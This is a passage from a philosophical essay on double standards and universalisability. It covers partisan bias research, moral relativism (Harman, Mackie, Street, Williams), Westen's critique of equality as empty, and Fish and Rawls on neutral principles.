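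People can apply the same rule to everyone and still reach uneven results if their politics affect how they see the facts, as Kahan argued about judges. Zilinsky (2025), in *What we learned about free speech in 2025*, describes research by Emily Kubin and colleagues in which people endorsed censorship when they thought a claim was both false and harmful, and were more likely to see harm in their opponents' ideas. *Students' motives for restricting academic freedom* (2025) tried to separate dislike of a view from concern about its effects, using invented campus talks. These varied in their politics, whether the speaker was a professor presenting research or a journalist giving an opinion, whether the talk recommended a policy, and whether campus groups had objected. According to Zilinsky, students' support for cancelling talks came partly from a belief that conservative speakers would do more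 harm. If so, the students may all be applying the principle that harmful talks should be stopped. Their critics then have to show that the belief about harm is mistaken, which a complaint about double standards does not do.

### Violence, and voters who punish their own side

Double standards about political violence are harder to explain innocently. *Mind the gap* reports an experiment about violence at a political rally that varied the attackers' party, the victims' party and the seriousness of the provocation. Democrats and Republicans were biased to a similar extent. Strong partisans were nearly three times as likely to justify violence against the other party as violence against their own. It is hard to think of a principle supporting this difference that most of them would be willing to state.

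A threefold difference can still be small in absolute terms, though. *Uncommon and nonpartisan* (2024) found that most Democrats and most Republicans opposed political violence and every violation of democratic norms in its survey. The survey measured overall support for such acts, so it does not show that people judge both sides alike, but low support limits how much damage their double standards could do. *Double Standards and Moral Misperceptions Among Political Partisans* (Buterbaugh, Ng and Gawronski, 2026) studied 455 people and found no double standards on most of its measures. It did find that members of each party thought the other side more spiteful and more supportive of violence.

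*Electoral costs of political retaliation* (Myers, Wander and McGrath, 2025) provides the clearest evidence against partisan double standards. Myers and colleagues ran the same experiment twice, with 528 and then 490 people, most of them Democrats or Republicans. Each participant read that the largest business in a state had criticised a bill that the governor supported. In one version the governor carried on, and in another he publicly denounced the business. In the harshest version he removed its tax benefits, called for a boycott and proposed a law to block its future projects. Myers and colleagues expected people to forgive this in a governor from their own party, and expected Republicans to be especially forgiving.

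They were wrong on both counts. On a scale from −10 to +10, retaliation reduced Democrats' willingness to re-elect a Democratic governor by 4.8 points and Republicans' willingness to re-elect a Republican by 3.1. Willingness to re-elect a governor of the opposing party fell less, by 2.0 points among Democrats and 2.4 among Republicans. Public denunciation made no difference, so participants were apparently reacting to the abuse of power and not just to the quarrel.

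Party loyalty still counted for a lot. A governor gained nearly 7 points from belonging to the participant's own party, more than he lost by retaliating. An opposing governor also started with less support to lose, which may be why his support fell less. So the experiment shows that people penalised retaliation by their own side at least as much as by the other, though their own side started with more support. This does not necessarily contradict Teas or Bram. In most of their stories the party gained votes, seats or power from breaking the rule, whereas a governor who ruins a local business gains nothing obvious for his party. People may hold their own side to the rules only when it has nothing to gain from breaking them.

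Voting for a rule-breaker is also weaker evidence of a double standard than it looks. A voter might judge fraud by her own party as harshly as fraud by the other, and still vote for her party because she cares more about abortion or taxes. She judges like cases alike but gives the judgement less weight than other people think she should. In *How Violations of Electoral Integrity Undermine Partisan Attachments*, Aarslew (2026) found something like this in three experiments. When people learned that their party had tampered with elections, few were willing to vote against it, but they felt less attached to it. Their attachment weakened mainly when the news came from a source on their own side.

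*Party over Democracy?* tested whether people fail to notice what their side is doing. In its experiments, some participants were told explicitly that a politician from their party had violated a core democratic principle, for example by banning opponents' gatherings. In a representative sample of American partisans, this lowered support for the politician only slightly. Some people seem to support their side even when they know it is breaking a principle they accept.

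Others may be following a conditional principle, such as "Keep to the rules as long as your opponents do." Both parties can hold it, and it is not obviously unreasonable. *The Subversion Dilemma* found, in a survey of 1,973 people, that the Americans who most feared that the other party would subvert democracy were also the most willing to subvert it themselves. Those fears are often exaggerated, and Bram's officials likewise overestimated how many of their opponents would support rigging the rules. In two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 people, reducing these fears made partisans more committed to democratic norms. The fear was therefore probably a real reason for at least some of them, because someone who only wanted an excuse could have found another.

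## Whether values depend on a perspective

People accused of a double standard sometimes reply that values are relative, and that what is right for one society or person may not be right for another. A story from Herodotus is often used to illustrate this. The Persian king Darius asked some Greeks what he would have to pay them to eat the bodies of their dead fathers, and they said no sum would be enough. He then asked some Callatians, an Indian people who ate their dead parents, what payment they would accept to burn the bodies instead, as the Greeks did. They cried out and begged him not to say such things.

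"Values are relative" can express at least four claims:

- People disagree about values.
- What is right depends on the circumstances, which include local customs.
- A principle may give different people different aims.
- Moral judgements are true or justified only relative to a standard, such as that of a culture or a person.

Only the last of these is moral relativism, though people often defend it with evidence for the others. The story in Herodotus is evidence of disagreement, which does not undermine universalisability. A Greek who thinks that everyone ought to burn the dead and a Callatian who thinks that everyone ought to eat them have both universalised their judgements. If each had judged only his own people's funerals, they would not have disagreed.

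They may not disagree deeply, since both could accept that people should honour their dead parents in whatever way counts as an honour where they live. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman (1978) gives a plainer example in *What Is Moral Relativism?*. Jack ought to drive on the left in England, and Mary ought to drive on the right in France. Because custom is a circumstance like any other, one principle covers both cases, that people should drive on the side that law and custom lay down.

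A principle can be universal even if it gives people different aims. "Each parent should care for their own children" requires Anna to look after her children and Ben to look after his, but it contains neither of their names. Philosophers call such principles agent-relative.

### Egoism

Ethical egoism, the view that everyone ought to pursue their own good and nothing else, is the hardest test of whether an agent-relative principle can be universal. It is easy to confuse with a different view:

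- ∀x (x ought to promote x's good)
- ∀x (x ought to promote Brian's good)

Only the first line is universal, because the second names an individual. Yet the Australian philosopher Brian Medlin argued in 1957 that anyone who holds the first is inconsistent. He thought that accepting an ultimate principle means approving of people acting on it. An egoist who tells everybody to put themselves first therefore wants Tom, Dick and himself each to come out on top, which is impossible. If he wants only his own success, his desires are consistent, but he has no advice for Tom and Dick.

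Medlin's argument depends on the premise that judging that people ought to do something involves wanting them to do it. This is close to Hare's claim that moral judgements are prescriptive, and an egoist can reject it. Jesse Kalin answered Medlin in 1970 with the example of a chess player who sees that her opponent ought to move his bishop and check her king, but hopes that he won't notice. The analogy is imperfect, because "ought" in chess only means what would help him win, and Medlin could say that a moral "ought" means more. But that is a dispute about what makes a view a moral one, and it does not show that the egoist contradicts himself.

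Kurt Baier offered a different argument in 1958. Two rivals for a presidency, B and K, would each gain by killing the other. By the egoist's principle, each ought to do so, which means K ought to stop B from doing what B ought to do. Baier found this absurd, but it is contradictory only if it is also wrong to stop people from doing what they ought to do, and no egoist would accept that. Sidgwick had already seen how little argument can do against egoism. If an egoist says that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, we can reply that other people's happiness must be equally good, but this reply doesn't apply if he says only that he ought to pursue his own.

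Egoism does worse on a universal practice test, and so do some much more appealing principles. Derek Parfit showed in 1984 how parents who care for their own children can all end up with worse-off children. Suppose each of two parents can either give her own child a benefit of 1 or give the other's child a benefit of 2. Whatever the other parent does, each helps her own child more by choosing the smaller benefit. If both do so, each child gets 1, but each would have got 2 if both parents had helped the other's child. Parfit thought this was an objection to ordinary morality, which is meant to be a code that people follow together, but he did not think it refuted egoism as a theory of what each person separately has reason to do.

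### Mackie's argument from disagreement

None of this requires moral truth to be relative. To show that it is, relativists need a reason to think that no standard is correct for everybody, and Mackie offered one in *Ethics*. He granted that disagreement alone proves little, since scientists disagree too. But scientists usually disagree because they draw speculative conclusions from poor evidence, which does not seem to explain moral disagreements between societies. People seem to approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. Mackie concluded that moral codes probably reflect ways of life rather than mostly distorted perceptions of objective values.

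A realist, who thinks that there are moral truths independent of what anyone values, can reply that societies disagree less than they seem to, because they apply the same basic principles in different circumstances. Mackie considered this reply and mentioned universalisability as a possible shared principle. He answered that people do not usually derive their judgements from such principles, but respond to something about an act that strikes them as right or wrong. This is true of most of us, but how people come to hold a judgement does not settle what, if anything, justifies it. Multiplication tables, for example, can be proved even though children learn them by rote.

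Realists also offer rival explanations of the disagreement that remains. Slaveholders made money from slavery and believed many falsehoods about the people they enslaved, which explains fairly well why they thought it permissible. If all moral disagreement were like this, it should shrink once people know the facts and have nothing to gain. Some of it has, but well-informed people with no obvious stake still disagree about whether it is wrong to eat animals. Mackie's argument seems to count somewhat against realism, but it depends on how much disagreement would remain among informed people with nothing to gain, which nobody knows.

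Even if Mackie's argument against objective values succeeds, it does not make relativism true. Most philosophers read Mackie as holding that all positive moral claims are untrue, as claims about witches are. In *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, Berker (2019) argues that Mackie rejected only the claim to objectivity that people build into moral talk, and thought that moral values exist but depend on human concerns. Berker points out that Mackie never wrote that there are no moral values, and that he defended a moral theory of his own later in the same book, *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong*. For Mackie, morality is "not to be discovered but to be made", and people who are making a morality can decide that its principles should apply to everyone.

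### Harman's agreements

Harman, who defends relativism, compares right and wrong with motion in *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the carriage but moving relative to the track, and there is no further question whether she is *really* moving. He thinks an act is likewise right or wrong only relative to a moral framework.

In a 1975 essay he suggested that these frameworks come from implicit agreements, in which people intend to act in certain ways provided that others do too. This would explain why most of us think it worse to harm someone than to fail to help. Everybody gains from an agreement not to harm, but a strong duty to help would mostly benefit the poor and weak, so the rich and strong would accept only a weaker one. This is quite plausible as an account of where some of our morality came from, but less attractive as an account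 of what makes morality binding, because animals and slaves have little to bargain with.

The 1978 paper gives a more exact definition. Two people, A and B, are under different moralities if:

1. A is subject to some moral demand D.
2. B is not subject to D, though B is subject to some moral demands.
3. No more basic moral demand applies to both of them and explains this by a difference in their situations.

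Jack and Mary do not meet the third condition, because the principle about law and custom explains why they should drive on different sides. Harman's own example is cruelty to animals. He thought that a demand not to cause animals needless suffering applied to typical middle-class Americans. But Richard Brandt's 1950s study of the Hopi suggested to him that the Hopi did not accept so strong a demand, and that ignorance or confusion was not the reason.

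The argument has two premises. The first is that a moral demand applies only to people who accept it, or who would accept it but for ignorance, bad reasoning or some mental defect. The second is that informed and rational people can differ "all the way down" in the demands they accept. The first premise is more doubtful. Harman thinks, for instance, that some professional criminals have no qualms about killing for gain and have made no mistake in reasoning, and that the demand not to kill therefore does not apply to them. Most people would say that it does, and that the criminals' indifference is part of what is wrong with them. Harman replies that a moral demand must give a person a compelling reason to comply, and that a reason must be able to motivate that person if he thinks clearly. A critic can accept either claim and reject the other.

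William Frankena objected that relativism violates universalisability. If a moral demand applies to person A and not to person B, there must be some difference between them, and so some general principle that covers both. Harman agrees, but says that this principle is a requirement of rationality, not a moral demand. A and B accept different things to begin with, so it is rational for them to accept different things now. This is consistent with supervenience, because what A and B accept is a non-moral difference between them.

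Harman, a relativist, accepts only part of ordinary universalisability. He rejects the principle that if an act would be wrong for him, it would be wrong for anyone in a similar situation, because other people may not share his morality. But he accepts the reverse, that if an act would be wrong for someone else, it would be wrong for him in a similar situation, so he may not allow himself what he forbids to others. His reason is that a relativist who calls another person's act wrong, without qualification, judges by his own morality and presupposes that the other person shares it.

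Harman's principle rules out much hypocrisy, but it fits awkwardly with the rest of his theory. Suppose a vegetarian accepts a demand not to eat meat and Harman does not. On his definition, she may be subject to a demand that does not apply to him, so eating meat would be wrong for her but not for him. He can say only that it is wrong *for her, as a vegetarian*. His principle therefore limits what relativists may assert as their own view, and gives less guidance about what people ought to do.

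### When two standards meet

A relativist can still accuse people of inconsistency, provided those people accept the standard they are breaking. For example, people who don't believe in objective values can still feel the force of Frederick Douglass's 1852 speech asking what the Fourth of July meant to a slave. Douglass pointed out that his audience celebrated a declaration that all men are created equal.

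The Spartans would have been harder to criticise by their own standards. According to Plutarch, their magistrates declared war every year on the helots, the people who farmed their land under compulsion, so that a Spartan could kill one without incurring religious guilt. They apparently cared about keeping their rule against unlawful killing, and the declaration gave them a way to do so. A relativist could question whether a war against one's own farm labourers is really a war. But if the Spartans had held that helots may be killed, a relativist would have found nothing in their standard to use against them.

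Under relativism, the two sides no longer have a common question to answer. A helot can threaten the Spartans, bargain with them or try to make them feel pity, and she can say that they are murderers by her standard, but not that they are wrong in some further sense. Realists would probably have done no better at changing Spartan minds, but they can say that the Spartans had got something wrong. Kagan, in *Answering Moral Skepticism*, adds that even if every society happened to accept the same code, relativists would have to regard its principles as contingent. If Sparta's outlook had spread everywhere, nobody in that world would have held a standard that condemned the killings.

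Bernard Williams defended a relativism that applies only at a distance. He distinguished *real* confrontations between outlooks, in which each side could adopt the other's way of life without losing its grip on reality, from *notional* ones, in which it could not. People today could imitate the life of a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai but not live it, because the societies in which those lives made sense no longer exist. Williams thought that we can understand such outlooks but that there is little point in asking whether they are right. Once two groups meet, however, it is too late for relativism to keep them apart, because they have to find some way of living together.

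Williams's relativism of distance fits our attitude to a samurai's sense of honour rather well, but not our attitude to the helots, whom we still think the Spartans treated unjustly even though nobody could now become a Spartan. Williams allowed that justice might be an exception. If it is, distance only rules out judging ways of life that wronged no one very seriously, and a universalist might be content not to judge those either.

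### The coherent Caligula

In *Morality as consistency in living* (1999), Allan Gibbard imagined a Caligula who values torturing people above everything else and has no other values or beliefs that conflict with this. Gibbard used the example against Korsgaard's attempt to find morality in the structure of practical reason. Like Hare's fanatic, this Caligula can be willing for others to torture him.

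*Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a commentary on the philosopher Sharon Street, sets out three verdicts. Kantians say that no such agent could exist, because anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to certain moral values. Realists say that he could exist but would be wrong about what he ought to do. Street's own view, which she calls Humean constructivism, is that a person has a reason to do something if and only if the judgement that she has one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements about reasons. On this view, Caligula has reason to torture people because his judgement that he does withstands that scrutiny.

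Street has several replies to those who find this repugnant. Hardly any actual person could be so coherent, so she is not licensing any actual torturer. If we could picture Caligula in full detail, his reasons might seem less strange. And nothing in her view stops the rest of us from condemning him or locking him up, since his reasons are not ours. The point about detail is the least convincing, because we could understand exactly how his mind works and still be appalled. The last point is better, because his victims are no less safe if we call him an enemy rather than a man who has made a mistake. But her view does change what we can say *to* him. Most people who tell a torturer to stop think that he has a reason to, whatever he cares about.

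Street's case against realism starts from the enormous influence natural selection has had on what people value. If that influence had nothing to do with the objective moral truth, our values could match that truth only by sheer luck. If selection instead made our ancestors good at detecting moral truths, then realists are offering a scientific hypothesis, and a simpler one is that people who valued their children and returned favours left more descendants, whether or not those values were correct. She concludes that realists should suspect they are as hopeless at recognising moral truth as they think Caligula is.

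*Moral Lottery* (2011) replies that this treats our values like a lottery ticket. We know that a particular ticket has almost no chance of winning because we know how the draw works and give every ticket the same chance. We don't have to give every possible moral system the same chance of being true. A realist can think it much more likely that pain is bad than that the purpose of life is to count blades of grass. This seems fair, but the realist uses the judgements in question to assign these probabilities, and Caligula could use the same method to favour his own values.

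Even if the realist is right, this may not matter to Caligula. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that knowing the fact of what we ought to do does not settle what to do. Caligula might agree that torture has the property of being wrong and ask why he should care about that property. The realist can answer that an error is still an error even if no one can be persuaded to care about it. So we may be right to call Caligula mistaken, but doing so may influence him no more than calling him an enemy would.

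### Three common rebuttals

The common objection that relativism refutes itself is a serious one for relativism about *everything*, but it does not apply to Harman's relativism about morality. Plato objected to Protagoras that if all truth is relative, then so is that claim, and others can ignore it. Harman says that right and wrong are relative, and he presents this as a fact about the world. His claim is not relative on his own view, because it is about morality but is not itself a moral judgement.

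This objection is more of a problem for Street, because she treats her own thesis as a judgement about reasons. According to that thesis, such a judgement can be true only relative to a standpoint, so a realist could say that it is false relative to his. Street answers that her evolutionary argument gives everyone, whatever their standpoint, conclusive reason to accept constructivism. Guardo shows in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* that this answer is incompatible with her view that reasons for belief also depend on the believer's standpoint. The argument assumes, for example, that we should judge scientific hypotheses by their simplicity and explanatory power, and a sufficiently eccentric believer might not judge them that way. But Guardo also points out that actual realists do, so the argument still applies to them. Constructivism is then much like Street's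 own condemnation of torture, in that nearly all real people have reason to accept it but some possible people do not.

Another rebuttal is that relativism cannot make sense of moral disagreement. If "Abortion is wrong" means "Abortion is wrong by my standard", then two people who argue about it disagree no more than two people who each say "I am hungry". This works against versions that make the truth of a judgement depend on the *speaker's* standard. Harman replies that speakers presuppose a shared morality, so they do disagree as long as they in fact share one. If they don't, he accepts that their claims do not conflict. The comparison with motion looks weakest here. People stop arguing about whether something is moving when they find out that one of them meant "relative to the train", but a vegetarian who finds out that a meat-eater has different basic values usually keeps arguing.

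Other relativists say that the two sides do contradict each other and that neither is at fault. Wright (2021) says in *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism and Faultless Disagreement* that most theorists have come to reject that idea as incoherent.

The objection does not apply to views that judge people by their own standards, which David Lyons distinguished in 1976 from views that use the standards of whoever is judging. If you and I argue about whether Caligula has reason to stop, Street can say that we disagree about the same question, which is what follows from Caligula's values. Her view faces the charge of repugnance instead. The objection also does not apply to agent-relative principles such as egoism, because two people can disagree about egoism as directly as about anything else.

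The third rebuttal concerns tolerance. Some relativists have argued that since "right" can only mean "right for a given society", no society should condemn or interfere with another. Williams called this the anthropologist's heresy. The argument concludes that every society has a duty, which contradicts its premise that all moral claims are relative. If a society's standards require it to convert its neighbours by force, relativism implies that doing so is right for that society.

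This defeats the argument for tolerance but not relativism itself. Neither Harman nor Street draws that argument's conclusion, and a relativist whose own standard values tolerance can practise it and urge it on people who share that standard. Harman notes that the principle that an act is wrong whenever the agent's society thinks it wrong may not be a form of relativism, since it looks like a moral principle that applies to everyone.

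### Do people treat moral claims as universal?

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what ordinary people mean by "wrong". Harman used to ask his students about invulnerable Martians who have no reason not to harm human beings. Some students said that it would not be wrong of the Martians to harm us. Others insisted that the Martians must have a moral reason, even if they had no selfish one. In an experiment published in 2011, Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues asked people to imagine two individuals who disagreed about whether an act was wrong. Participants were less inclined to say that one of the two must be mistaken when one came from a very different culture, and even less inclined when one was an alien with a very strange psychology. Williams might have expected roughly this result, although participants may have doubted that the alien meant the same thing by "wrong".

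Zhang, Tong and Peng (2024), in *Moral Believer or Moral Problem-Solver?*, suggest that people's answers depend on how the question is put. In their first study, 200 people on a Chinese online platform judged either abstract statements or solutions to particular problems. One statement said that monogamy is the only acceptable form of marriage. The matching solution was a law legalising polygamy in a country that had lost much of its male population in a war. Participants who agreed with what they read rated how far it applied to all times, situations and cultures. The monogamy statement scored 5.20 out of 7, and the polygamy law scored 3.57. Scores for birth control and land reform differed in the same direction.

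The evidence is weak because the two groups judged different proposals, and only about half as many people agreed with the polygamy law as with the statement about monogamy. The questions also measured whether a proposal was general, not whether it was universal in Hare's sense. Someone who denies that every country should allow polygamy may still think that *any* country which had lost so many men could do so, but Zhang and colleagues did not ask about that.

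## Whether universal principles are empty or assume what is in dispute

Someone who rejects relativism altogether can still doubt that universal principles are much use in an argument. Suppose there is a correct answer to whether the council should license the disliked group's march. The two sides still need a principle from which to argue towards it. If both of them accept the principle, it may be too thin to decide anything, and if it does decide something, the losing side may never have accepted it. Put as an argument:

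1. The only principle that all sides accept is that like cases should be treated alike.
2. This principle decides nothing without a standard for which cases are alike.
3. Every such standard rests on a value that some side rejects.
4. So no principle can both decide cases and be neutral between the sides.

Hegel made an early version of this argument when he complained that Kant could condemn theft only by assuming that there ought to be property. American lawyers argued over the first two premises in the 1980s, and Stanley Fish is the best-known defender of the third.

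### Westen's tautology

In a 1982 article, Westen argued that the principle of treating likes alike has lasted for thousands of years because it has no content. If it covered only people who are alike in every respect, it would apply to nobody, and if being alike in some respect were enough, we would have to treat everybody the same. So it must cover people who are alike in the relevant respects, and we need a rule about who should get what to know which respects are relevant.

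Suppose the rule is that anyone who can drive safely may have a licence. Two applicants can both drive safely, so the rule gives them both a licence. If we add that they should be treated alike, we only repeat that each should get what the rule already gives them. Westen thought the addition was also harmful, because people who believe that equality has content of its own draw bad conclusions from it. He wanted lawyers and philosophers to stop using equality to explain anything.

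In *The Substance of Equality*, a review of Westen's later book on the subject, Waldron (1991) gives an example that at first supports Westen. The constitution of a racially divided country gives citizens the right to assemble peacefully. The police leave white demonstrators alone but always break up Black citizens' meetings. The Black demonstrators may call this unequal, but a ban on everybody's demonstrations would not satisfy them. Each of them has the right because she is a citizen, and it is incidental that other people have it too. Waldron says that in a case like this, the appeal to equality adds nothing to universalisability.

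This may understate the demonstrators' complaint. If the police broke up every meeting, Black citizens would still lose their right, but nobody would be singling them out, and most of them would surely see that as a different wrong. Westen could reply that they have a second right, not to be singled out by race, and that this too is a rule with its own content.

Burton, in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, published the same year as Westen's article, accepted much of Westen's logic and used it to criticise rules. If one state made it a crime to hang the Governor in effigy and another made it a crime to hang any person, including the Governor, everyone could see that the First Amendment's protection of "the freedom of speech" covers hanging the effigy but not the killing. Yet those words don't distinguish the two acts, since both express a political opinion and both harm the Governor's interests.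 Burton thinks we decide by comparison. Burning or hanging an effigy is more like giving a lecture against the Governor's policies, and hanging the Governor is more like murdering one's spouse.

Lawyers have more detailed tests for such cases, but these do not remove the difficulty. Under one test, a law that limits speech must be necessary to protect a compelling state interest. According to Burton, this amounts to saying that free speech is more important than the law unless the law is more important than free speech. So applying rules and judging which cases are alike depend on each other. If dependence on something else makes an idea empty, rules are empty too, and lawyers would have nothing left to argue with. Burton concludes that Westen's method must be at fault.

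He is persuasive about phrases like "freedom of speech", but less so about "sixteen or over", which an official can apply to one applicant without thinking about any other. His reply also does not weaken the second premise of the dilemma. He agrees that we need values from outside the principle of equality to say which cases are alike, and adds that we need them even after everyone has agreed on a rule. Two sides could both accept free speech, for example, and still disagree about every hard case.

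### Whether the formal principle has any force

Chemerinsky (1983), in *In Defense of Equality*, objected that Westen had proved only the obvious point that equality is not enough by itself. He argued that we still need it because no other concept shows that treating people differently matters at all. On this view, a council that grants one permit and refuses another owes an explanation. Westen (1983), in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals*, replied that equality is empty by its very meaning, and illustrated this with the Declaration of Independence's claim that all men are created equal.

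In his later book he also attacked the popular presumption in favour of equal treatment. The principle of treating likes alike applies to cases that are alike, but people appeal to the presumption when they do not know whether the cases are alike. Waldron illustrates this with a parent who finds the playroom wrecked. The evidence shows that three of the four children did it, and they are punished, but it is unclear whether the fourth took part. A presumption of equality supports punishing him too, whereas a presumption of innocence supports letting him off, and there is no logical reason to prefer either presumption.

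Chemerinsky can give up that presumption and keep the weaker demand that different treatment needs a reason. The parent can meet this demand by pointing to the evidence. But the council can also meet it by saying that the disliked group is dislikeable, unless someone adds a standard that excludes this reason.

Kent Greenawalt, who had defended a modest version of Wechsler's neutral principles, found a case in which the formal principle seems to supply a reason on its own. Identical twins with identical backgrounds are equally to blame for a burglary. The first twin gets probation. The judge who sentences the second thinks that both deserve prison. Greenawalt held that this judge still has a reason to choose probation, because the first twin received it. The reason cannot come from the judge's own views about burglary, which favor prison.

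Westen answered that a principle with this result "tells us we should do something we know we should not do". *Concept, Principle, and Norm*, a paper on equality before the law that quotes his answer, points out that this follows only if the principle overrides all other reasons. The principle might give the judge one reason among several, which grows stronger the more often courts have treated similar offenders the same way. Equal treatment is then more than a by-product of applying the law correctly, because a court that starts to sentence correctly after years of mistakes will treat new offenders differently from earlier ones.

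The paper concludes that this principle is false, though not trivial. Suppose a court has wrongly jailed nine people for an offence that deserves a fine. It is hard to believe that this gives the court any reason to jail a tenth.

Peters (2000), in *Outcomes, Reasons, and Equality*, tests the same idea with a family example. A father gives his daughter Emily a slice of chocolate cake, then decides he shouldn't have because of the sugar and fat. Her brother Andy now asks for his. The father might give in to avoid a quarrel, or so that both children will think him fair, but these reasons concern consequences. To remove them, Peters changes the case so that Emily leaves for a rehearsal before Andy comes home, and neither ever learns what the other ate. He suspects that many people would still feel some reason to give Andy the cake, and he thinks they are mistaken. In an earlier article, Peters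 had argued that a principle of this kind either provides no independent reason or contradicts itself.

Greenawalt replied that people, at least in Western societies, feel strongly that they should not be treated worse than their equals, and that good decision-makers give way to this feeling to some extent. Peters counts giving way as another concern with consequences. But as Greenawalt noted, the feeling itself is not about consequences. The second twin can complain that he did worse than his equal, whereas the tenth offender has no complaint if he does better than the other nine, although they have a serious one. Perhaps, then, the formal principle gives people some protection against being treated worse than others like them, but gives nobody a reason to extend a harm to more people.

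Even on this generous view, the formal principle doesn't help the first judge, who had to choose between probation and prison with no earlier identical case to follow. And no two real offenders are alike in every respect. The criminal law scholar Dan Markel believed that equal justice requires similar punishments for similar crimes by similarly placed offenders, so he opposed mercy and wanted guidelines to limit judges' discretion. Hessick (2026), in *Equality and Justice*, objects that any rule written in advance will leave out some differences that matter, so offenders who deserve different sentences will get the same one. Markel could reply that judges who are free to consider every difference will also consider some that shouldn't matter. Neither denies that like cases call for like treatment. The second premise is therefore slightly too strong, but the formal principle decides so little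 that the dilemma can remain after the premise is corrected.

### Equal concern

Waldron thinks that Westen went wrong at a later point. Westen treated the choice of a standard as a separate matter in which equality plays no part, but people often argue about standards by asking whether they show equal concern for everyone affected. Waldron's main example is from the Gulf War of 1991. As he describes it, Israel issued gas masks to its citizens during Iraqi missile attacks but not to its subjects in the occupied territories, and said that there were not enough to go round. He compares three rules for distributing them:

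- Citizens come first.
- Rescue workers come first.
- The people most vulnerable to an attack come first.

Officials could apply any of these rules evenly, so the formal principle cannot choose between them. But the second rule also benefits people who get no mask, because they may need rescuing. The third can bring people closer to the same level of safety. If people with a sealed room have a 10 per cent chance of being harmed and those without one have a 50 per cent chance, masks for the second group might reduce their risk to about 10 per cent. The first rule offers non-citizens nothing. Equal concern counts against putting citizens first, so it can hardly be empty, even though it does not settle whether rescue workers or vulnerable people should come first.

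A defender of the first rule could say that every state should protect its own citizens first, which is an agent-relative principle that names no country. He would then have to explain why the state did not have a similar duty to protect the people it governed in the territories.

Equal concern is not neutral either. Waldron quotes the English philosopher Hastings Rashdall, who wrote in 1907 that the well-being and perhaps the existence of countless Chinese and Black people might have to be sacrificed so that a much smaller number of white men could live a higher life. Rashdall saw that equal consideration alone could not support this view, but he held it anyway. A principle that forbids ranking human beings by worth contradicts his view. Waldron has shown that a principle of equality can decide cases, but the principle he uses is one that Rashdall rejected, as the third premise implies.

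### Fish on free speech and the Tennessee readers

In *The Trouble with Principle* (1999), Fish argues that there are no neutral principles. Like Schauer, he thinks any principle with content reflects somebody's values, and he adds that people use the word "neutral" to hide those values. He also thinks the search for neutrality has done harm, because people who look only at the form of an act overlook its history. They can then equate a university's attempt to admit more Black students with a law that kept Black students out, since both consider race.

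Fish's favourite example is free speech. John Milton's *Areopagitica* (1644) attacks the licensing of books, but Milton says near the end that he does not mean to tolerate Catholicism, which he thought would destroy all other religions if it could. Fish, a Milton scholar, doesn't regard this as a lapse, because he thinks people value speech as a means to something else, such as truth, self-government or salvation, and stop protecting it when it threatens that end. Modern law has its own exceptions for threats, fraud and libel. On Fish's view, people who want to ban racist insults and people who want to protect them disagree about which harms are serious, and it is misleading for either side to claim that it alone stands for principle.

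But a principle can have a purpose and still bind the people who hold it. A judge who protects political speech for the sake of self-government has to protect the leaflets of parties she detests. Milton's exception looks unprincipled because it picks out a rival church. If he had refused to tolerate any church that would suppress the others, his principle would have been universal, and it would have applied to many Protestants. Fish can accept all this and still say that the judge is not neutral between people who care most about self-government and people who care most about saving souls.

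That conflict reached the courts in Tennessee after the schools of Hawkins County adopted a new series of reading books in 1983. Vicki Frost and several other Christian parents objected to stories that touched on magic, telepathy, evolution and other religions, and to the general impression that all faiths are worth considering. Some schools let the children use different books until the school board stopped this. The parents sued, and a trial judge ruled that the children could leave the room during reading lessons and learn to read at home. In *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education* (1987), a federal appeals court reversed the ruling. Chief Judge Pierce Lively reasoned that the schools had only exposed the children to ideas and had not made them affirm or deny any belief. He added that the tolerance schools teach requires only a willingness to "live and let live", not acceptance of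 other religions as equal to one's own.

Fish thinks that the court assumed what was in dispute. It distinguished exposing children to an idea from making them believe it, and this distinction assumes that a person looks over the available ideas and then chooses among them. Frost did not want her children to choose where the Bible had already given the answer. She thought that learning to treat the faith as one option among many would itself harm them, and the court declared this harmless. On Fish's reading, the judges enforced one creed, open-mindedness, against another and called the result neutral.

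The Supreme Court later moved closer to the position of parents like Frost. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), it ruled six to three that, while the case continued, a Maryland school district had to let parents withdraw their children from lessons using storybooks with gay and transgender characters. The majority thought the books did more than expose children to ideas, because they presented certain values as the right ones. The dissenters thought public schools could hardly function if parents could object to anything their children might come across. The majority's rule is not neutral either, since it gives parents' wishes priority over whatever the children might have gained from the lessons.

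The political theorist Stephen Macedo wrote in 1995 that liberals should admit that lessons in tolerance like those in *Mozert* make it harder for some parents to pass on their faith. But he argued that families have no right to be excused from reasonable civic education on that ground. He thus agrees with much of Fish's description but denies that the schools have anything to apologise for.

### One principle, several reasons

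John Rawls tried to show that a principle can decide cases without depending on any one side's deepest values. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he imagined people with very different philosophies and religions who support the same political principles for their own reasons, which he called an overlapping consensus. A Christian might support religious freedom because God wants faith to be free, and a follower of Kant might support it because people should govern their own lives. Rawls distinguished this from a truce. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century often tolerated one another only because neither side could win, and each was ready to stop when it became stronger. People in an overlapping consensus would keep to their principles even if they gained power, because they think the principles are right.

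This exposes a weakness in the third premise. The Christian and the Kantian each reject the other's reason for religious freedom, so the principle rests on values that some side rejects, yet neither rejects the principle itself.

Fish replies that Rawls gets agreement by deciding who counts. Rawls expects agreement only among "reasonable" views, and he calls people reasonable if they want fair terms of cooperation and accept that sincere and intelligent people will keep disagreeing about religion and morality. Those who would refuse to join the consensus tend not to meet this definition. Fish is right that Rawls has no argument that would persuade everyone. But Rawls was asking how people who want to live together on fair terms can do so when they disagree about nearly everything else. Many people want to live this way, including many who are very devout.

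Rawls also conceded more about schools than his critics sometimes allow. He thought that children should at least learn that they have freedom of conscience and that leaving one's religion is not a crime. He accepted, with regret, that even this might in practice draw some children towards a liberal outlook. So he did not claim that his principles would affect every way of life equally, which he considered impossible. It helps to separate three things that "neutral" can mean here:

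- A policy is neutral in *aim* if it does not set out to promote one view of the good over others.
- It is neutral in *effect* if it makes no view harder to hold or pass on than any other.
- It is neutral in *justification* if the case for it does not depend on one view's being better than others.

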